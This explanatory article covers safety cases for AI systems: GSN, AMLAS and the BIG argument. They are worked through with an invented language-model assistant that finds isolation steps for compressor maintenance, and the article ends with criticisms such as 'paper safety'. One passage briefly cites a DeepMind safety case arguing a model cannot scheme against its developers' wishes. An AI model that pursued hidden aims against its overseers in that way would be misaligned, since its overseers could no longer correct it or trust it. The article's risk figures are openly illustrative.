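Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at the Windscale site, according to Habli and colleagues. Stroud (2026), in slides from the consultancy NCC Group, traces them to Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988. The nuclear use came first, but the practice reached oil and gas through Cullen's report, and offshore operators must now submit a safety case. The Piper Alpha disaster began when a night crew restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance.

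With a checklist, the regulator specifies the precautions and the operator shows that each one is in place. In a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses the precautions and argues that they achieve it. An assistant that cites superseded manuals would still pass a checklist item such as "answers include citations". In a safety case, the operator would have to explain which errors the citations help people catch. A certificate for the supplier's management system could support that argument but not replace it.

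### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York developed GSN by combining the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument with a method for breaking software requirements into goals, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a record from REF, the UK's national assessment of university research. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy is an explanation of how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Other symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications.

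Safety cases sometimes leave out the reasoning that connects a claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for putting evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A test report cannot support such a claim unless someone explains why the test resembles a real attack.

The current version of the notation also covers confidence arguments, which defend the quality of the evidence, and dialectic, which records challenges to the case. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists both among the areas that changed.

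### AMLAS and the BIG argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The last column of the table below applies them to an assistant that finds maintenance steps.

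| Stage | What it asks for | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The safety requirements that fall on the component | Each answer includes every isolation step in the approved procedure |
| Safety requirements | A measurable version of those requirements | At most 1 in 100 safety-relevant answers omits a step |
| Data management | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | The collection holds the current procedure for every machine |
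| Model learning | Reasons for the way the developer created the model | The company can justify its choice of model and settings, but not the supplier's training |
| Verification | Tests against the requirements | Tests with questions that the developers have not seen |
| Deployment | Integration with the wider system, and tests of the result | A trial with technicians and the people who issue work permits |

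The process is demanding. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes, and reports 34 resulting items of safety evidence.

AMLAS only partly fits a rented language model, because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before release. Habli and colleagues describe how developers reduced a hazard by retraining software that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The first version recommended a sudden large change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers penalised such changes during training, removed one input and added another, and the share fell to 8%. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it like this, so it has to control the hazard through the search software, the display and the working procedures.

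The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) puts the model into a larger safety case with four kinds of argument:

- The ethics argument asks who benefits and who bears the risk. At a gas plant, the company saves time while the technician stands next to the pipework, so technicians should have a say in what risk is acceptable.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the complete system and its controls, including human oversight.
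- An argument for a purpose-specific model covers the defined task, using AMLAS. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying retrieval here.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers what the underlying model can do in any setting, with evidence from evaluations, audits and attempts to make it misbehave. They warn that work on this kind of argument is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny.

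For a company that rents its model, the system argument matters most, because the company controls its own permits and valves.

### The compressor-station assistant

The assistant in this invented example helps technicians find maintenance steps at a compressor station, which raises the pressure of gas to keep it moving along a pipeline. *Integrating a Knowledge-Grounded RAG Chatbot for Multi-Tenant Industrial Machinery Troubleshooting* (De Silva, 2026) describes a real chatbot for a similar job.

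The assistant is intended for qualified technicians, who may use it to find steps in the approved procedures for the station's compressors. They must check its answer against the approved procedure before they start work. Nobody may use it to issue a permit, change an isolation or diagnose a running machine. It runs on the office network and has no connection to the controls.

A technician asks how to replace a shaft seal on compressor C-2. The approved procedure requires closing and locking the suction valve, the discharge valve and a small loading valve that lets gas into the casing before startup, then venting the casing. The assistant's answer omits the loading valve. The technician vents the casing and the gauge reads zero. But if the loading valve leaks or somebody opens it, gas flows back into the casing while the seal is out.

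The risk estimate starts with 20,000 questions a year. If 10% are safety-relevant and the assistant answers 1% of those wrongly, it gives 20 dangerous answers. (The estimate cautiously treats each as an omitted isolation step.) The technician's check against the approved procedure stops 95% of them. The permit issuer, who must approve the isolation before work starts, stops 90% of the rest:

20,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 20 wrong answers a year

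20 × (1 − 0.95) = 1 after the procedure check

1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.1 after the permit check

An incomplete isolation would therefore reach the job about once in ten years. The station can now write the case down in GSN's terms:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant is acceptably safe for finding maintenance steps at this station |
| Context | The written intended use, the station's layout and its permit system |
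| Strategy | Deal with each identified hazard separately |
| Smaller goal | An omitted isolation step reaches the job no more than 0.1 times a year |
| Solutions | Question logs, test results, and trials of both checks |
| Assumption | The two checks do not share a source of error |
| Recorded doubt | The search index may hold an outdated procedure |

A full case would have a similar branch for every other hazard, such as a wrong torque. It would also need a confidence argument that the list of hazards is complete.

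### Is once in ten years acceptable?

The estimate is not an injury rate, because the loading valve may hold or the technician may notice the gas in time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable level of risk on existing standards, the views of experts and users, or the performance of an existing system. At the station, the existing system is a technician searching the manuals by hand. If technicians working that way overlook an isolation step in 0.5% of the same 2,000 safety-relevant cases, 0.05 overlooked steps a year would get past the same two checks. The assistant's rate of 0.1 a year, though small, would be double that.

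Changing the assistant would probably be better than adding a third check. Ordinary software can look up the isolation section by equipment number and display it in full, so the language model never rewrites it. If this reduced wrong answers from 1% to 0.1%, the final figure would fall to 0.01 a year. Testers could also verify most of the lookup in the usual way, by comparing the displayed section with the approved one for every compressor.

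Adjusting the search alone may not be enough. *RAGuard*, a study of maintenance support for offshore wind farms, measured the share of relevant safety passages that reached the language model. Ordinary retrieval found almost none. Modified versions, including one that reserved places in the results for safety material, raised the share to more than 50%. Even then, it would be hard to justify claiming that only 1% of an assistant's safety-relevant answers are wrong if it misses up to half of the safety passages.

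### Evidence for each figure

Each of the estimate's five inputs needs its own evidence. The last column of the table gives 95% upper limits for the four percentages.

| Input | Evidence the station might have | What the true value could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 questions a year | Logs from a pilot, adjusted for the busy maintenance season | Twice as many questions would double the risk |
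| 10% are safety-relevant | Experts classify 1,000 logged questions at random and find 100 | 12% |
| 1% of those answers are wrong | The assistant makes 5 errors on 500 safety-relevant test questions | 2.1% |
| The procedure check misses 5% | Technicians catch 57 of 60 planted omissions | 12% |
| The permit check misses 10% | Issuers catch 27 of 30 planted omissions | 24% |

With all four percentages at their upper limits, the result is about 1.5 a year instead of 0.1. All four are unlikely to be that bad at once, but the station should publish this range with the estimate. The two checks add most of the uncertainty, so more trials with planted omissions would reduce it more than classifying another 1,000 questions.

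The permit figure needs to be measured on omissions like those that technicians miss, because only those reach the issuer. They are probably harder to spot than average, so issuers who catch 90% of ordinary omissions might catch only half of these. To get 30 past the technicians, the station would need to plant about 600 at the first check. It could instead collect examples that technicians have missed and put similar ones straight into permit applications. Before work starts, it would remove any that the issuers miss.

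### When both checks use the same faulty text

Multiplying 5% by 10% is valid only if the second check catches 90% of whatever the first one misses. Suppose the search index still holds a procedure written before engineers added the loading valve, and the assistant quotes it. The technician checks the answer by clicking the assistant's link, which opens the same old procedure, and the permit issuer works from an isolation list copied from that procedure. Neither check can find the error, even though everyone follows the rules.

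| Situation | Incomplete isolations that reach the job each year |
|---|---|
| Both checks work as assumed | 0.1 |
| The permit issuer copies the technician's list without checking it | 1 |
| 1 of the 20 wrong answers comes from text that both checks also use | 1.1 |
| All 20 come from such text | 20 |

A single shared error makes the risk 11 times as high. Better reviewers would make little difference, because the other 19 wrong answers together contribute less than 0.1.

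The station therefore has to separate the sources. The technician should open the procedure from the register of current documents, not through the assistant's link. The permit issuer should draw up the isolation list from the current piping diagram and compare it with the valves on site. If the approved procedure itself omits the loading valve, the assistant adds no risk, because technicians without an assistant would make the same mistake. The permit check against the diagram can still catch the omission.

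### After release

Habli and colleagues describe a safety case for AI as a living approach that changes as new evidence arrives. But the station can't confirm its final figure by waiting, because it would need 30 years without an incomplete isolation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 a year. It has to monitor the errors that the checks catch, which are much more common.

For each answer, the software should log the question, the passages it retrieved, their revision numbers, the model version and the final text. It should also log whether the technician opened the approved procedure. When somebody finds that the C-2 procedure is out of date, the station can use the revision numbers to trace every answer based on it and warn the people who asked. Technicians need a quick way to report a wrong answer from the screen where it appears.

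At the assumed rates, they should catch and report about 19 omissions a year, or 1.6 a month. Five or more in one month would happen by chance only about once every three and a half years. The station could withdraw the assistant if that happens, until someone finds the cause. It should stop using the assistant immediately if one omission gets past both checks.

Too few reports are also a warning. Three months without a report would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The assistant may have improved, or the technicians may have stopped checking. The log of opened procedures would help show which.

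A named engineer should approve every change to the model, instructions or search settings after the station has rerun its tests and amended the safety case. The software can enforce this by blocking answers if the model version differs from the one in the safety case. The station should keep the previous version available in case the new one performs worse. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or ignored change-management procedures among the industry's safety problems, so the station should also check that people follow its own procedures.

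Finally, the station must be able to work without the assistant, or managers will hesitate to withdraw it. Technicians could search the register by hand for one week each quarter. This would keep them in practice and replace the invented 0.5% error rate for manual searches with a measured one.

### Published cases for language models

The closest published example comes from healthcare. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, built a safety case in GSN for an automated assistant that British hospitals already use to talk to patients. The safety case includes a hazard log and separate safety requirements for the system, the model and its data. The assistant sorts what patients say into categories of intent, so it may have a narrower range of hazards than a model that composes free text.

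*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studies free text in summaries of medical consultations. It proposes a way to classify a model's errors and assess the danger to patients. This method could supply evidence for a safety case, but a hospital would still have to add the argument about how clinicians use the summaries.

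In a 2023 pilot, British nuclear regulators and companies worked through mock safety, security and environment cases for two uses of AI. They recommended introducing AI in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports a similar international exercise on real-time monitoring of nuclear plants. Both applications in the latest British project analysed images or video (ONR, 2026), so the project offers little guidance on an assistant that writes text.

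AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models, but these address a different danger. In its safety case, Google DeepMind argues that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes, though such a model can still omit a loading valve. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers a review of that case.

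Feakins and colleagues also object that such cases concentrate on tests before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test flights didn't crash. The compressor station has this problem too, since its staff can't see most of the decisions behind a rented model. They can make careful decisions about everything around the model, which is another reason to remove the isolation section from the model's tasks.

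### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this criticism for years, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that research has shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an unbiased case.

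Defenders reply that writing the argument down exposes hidden assumptions. Both effects are plausible, and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts on advanced AI disagree about which is stronger. The station can reduce the bias by asking someone outside the project to argue that the assistant is unsafe. That person might ask where the permit issuer's isolation list came from, which the project team has little reason to ask. With GSN's dialectic notation, the team can record the challenge in the case and keep it there even after answering it.

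### Paper safety

The best-known failure is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, recalls in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the military outsourced the case and received a large amount of paper that declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. He called this "paper safety". The consultants charged more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

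According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, his review recommended that the military bring its safety cases in-house and make them shorter and more proportionate to the risk. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that approach. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* answers the charge that industry likes safety cases because they are easy, arguing that companies have to take much more responsibility for managing risk. However, Nimrod shows that an expensive safety case can still be worthless.

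Language models make paper safety easier to produce, since a model can write a long, fluent safety case in minutes. The compressor station's case has done some good if it has changed something in practice, for example if the permit issuer now works from the piping diagram because of it.

### Invented probabilities

Critics also object that the numbers make guesses look more precise than they are. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results. Supporters usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The compressor example has the same weakness, because all its inputs are invented.

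Even estimates based on tests can vary widely. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* examined how 14 language models might handle conversations with suicidal users. Its estimates of the chance that a hazard leads to a hazardous situation ranged from 2 in 100 million to 2.6 in 10,000, a factor of 13,000. A developer who published only one of these figures would make the estimate seem more certain than it is.

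Rough numbers can still guide decisions. In the compressor example, separating the sources for the two checks is worthwhile whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1.5 a year. The decision to release the assistant depends more on the figure, because the station might accept 0.1 but reject 1.5. For that decision, the station needs measured inputs and a range that reflects the uncertainty.

### Do safety cases work?

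Habli and colleagues concede that companies adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Sujan et al. (2016) also report a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators supervise companies. *Safety Cases* offers the defence that most other safety activities are equally unproven. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers another untested method, but it does not show that safety cases prevent accidents.

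The station can at least test its own reviewers. Before the final review, someone could plant a flaw in the case, such as a trial of the permit check that used the outdated isolation list. If the reviewers approve the case without finding the flaw, their approval of the rest deserves less confidence.
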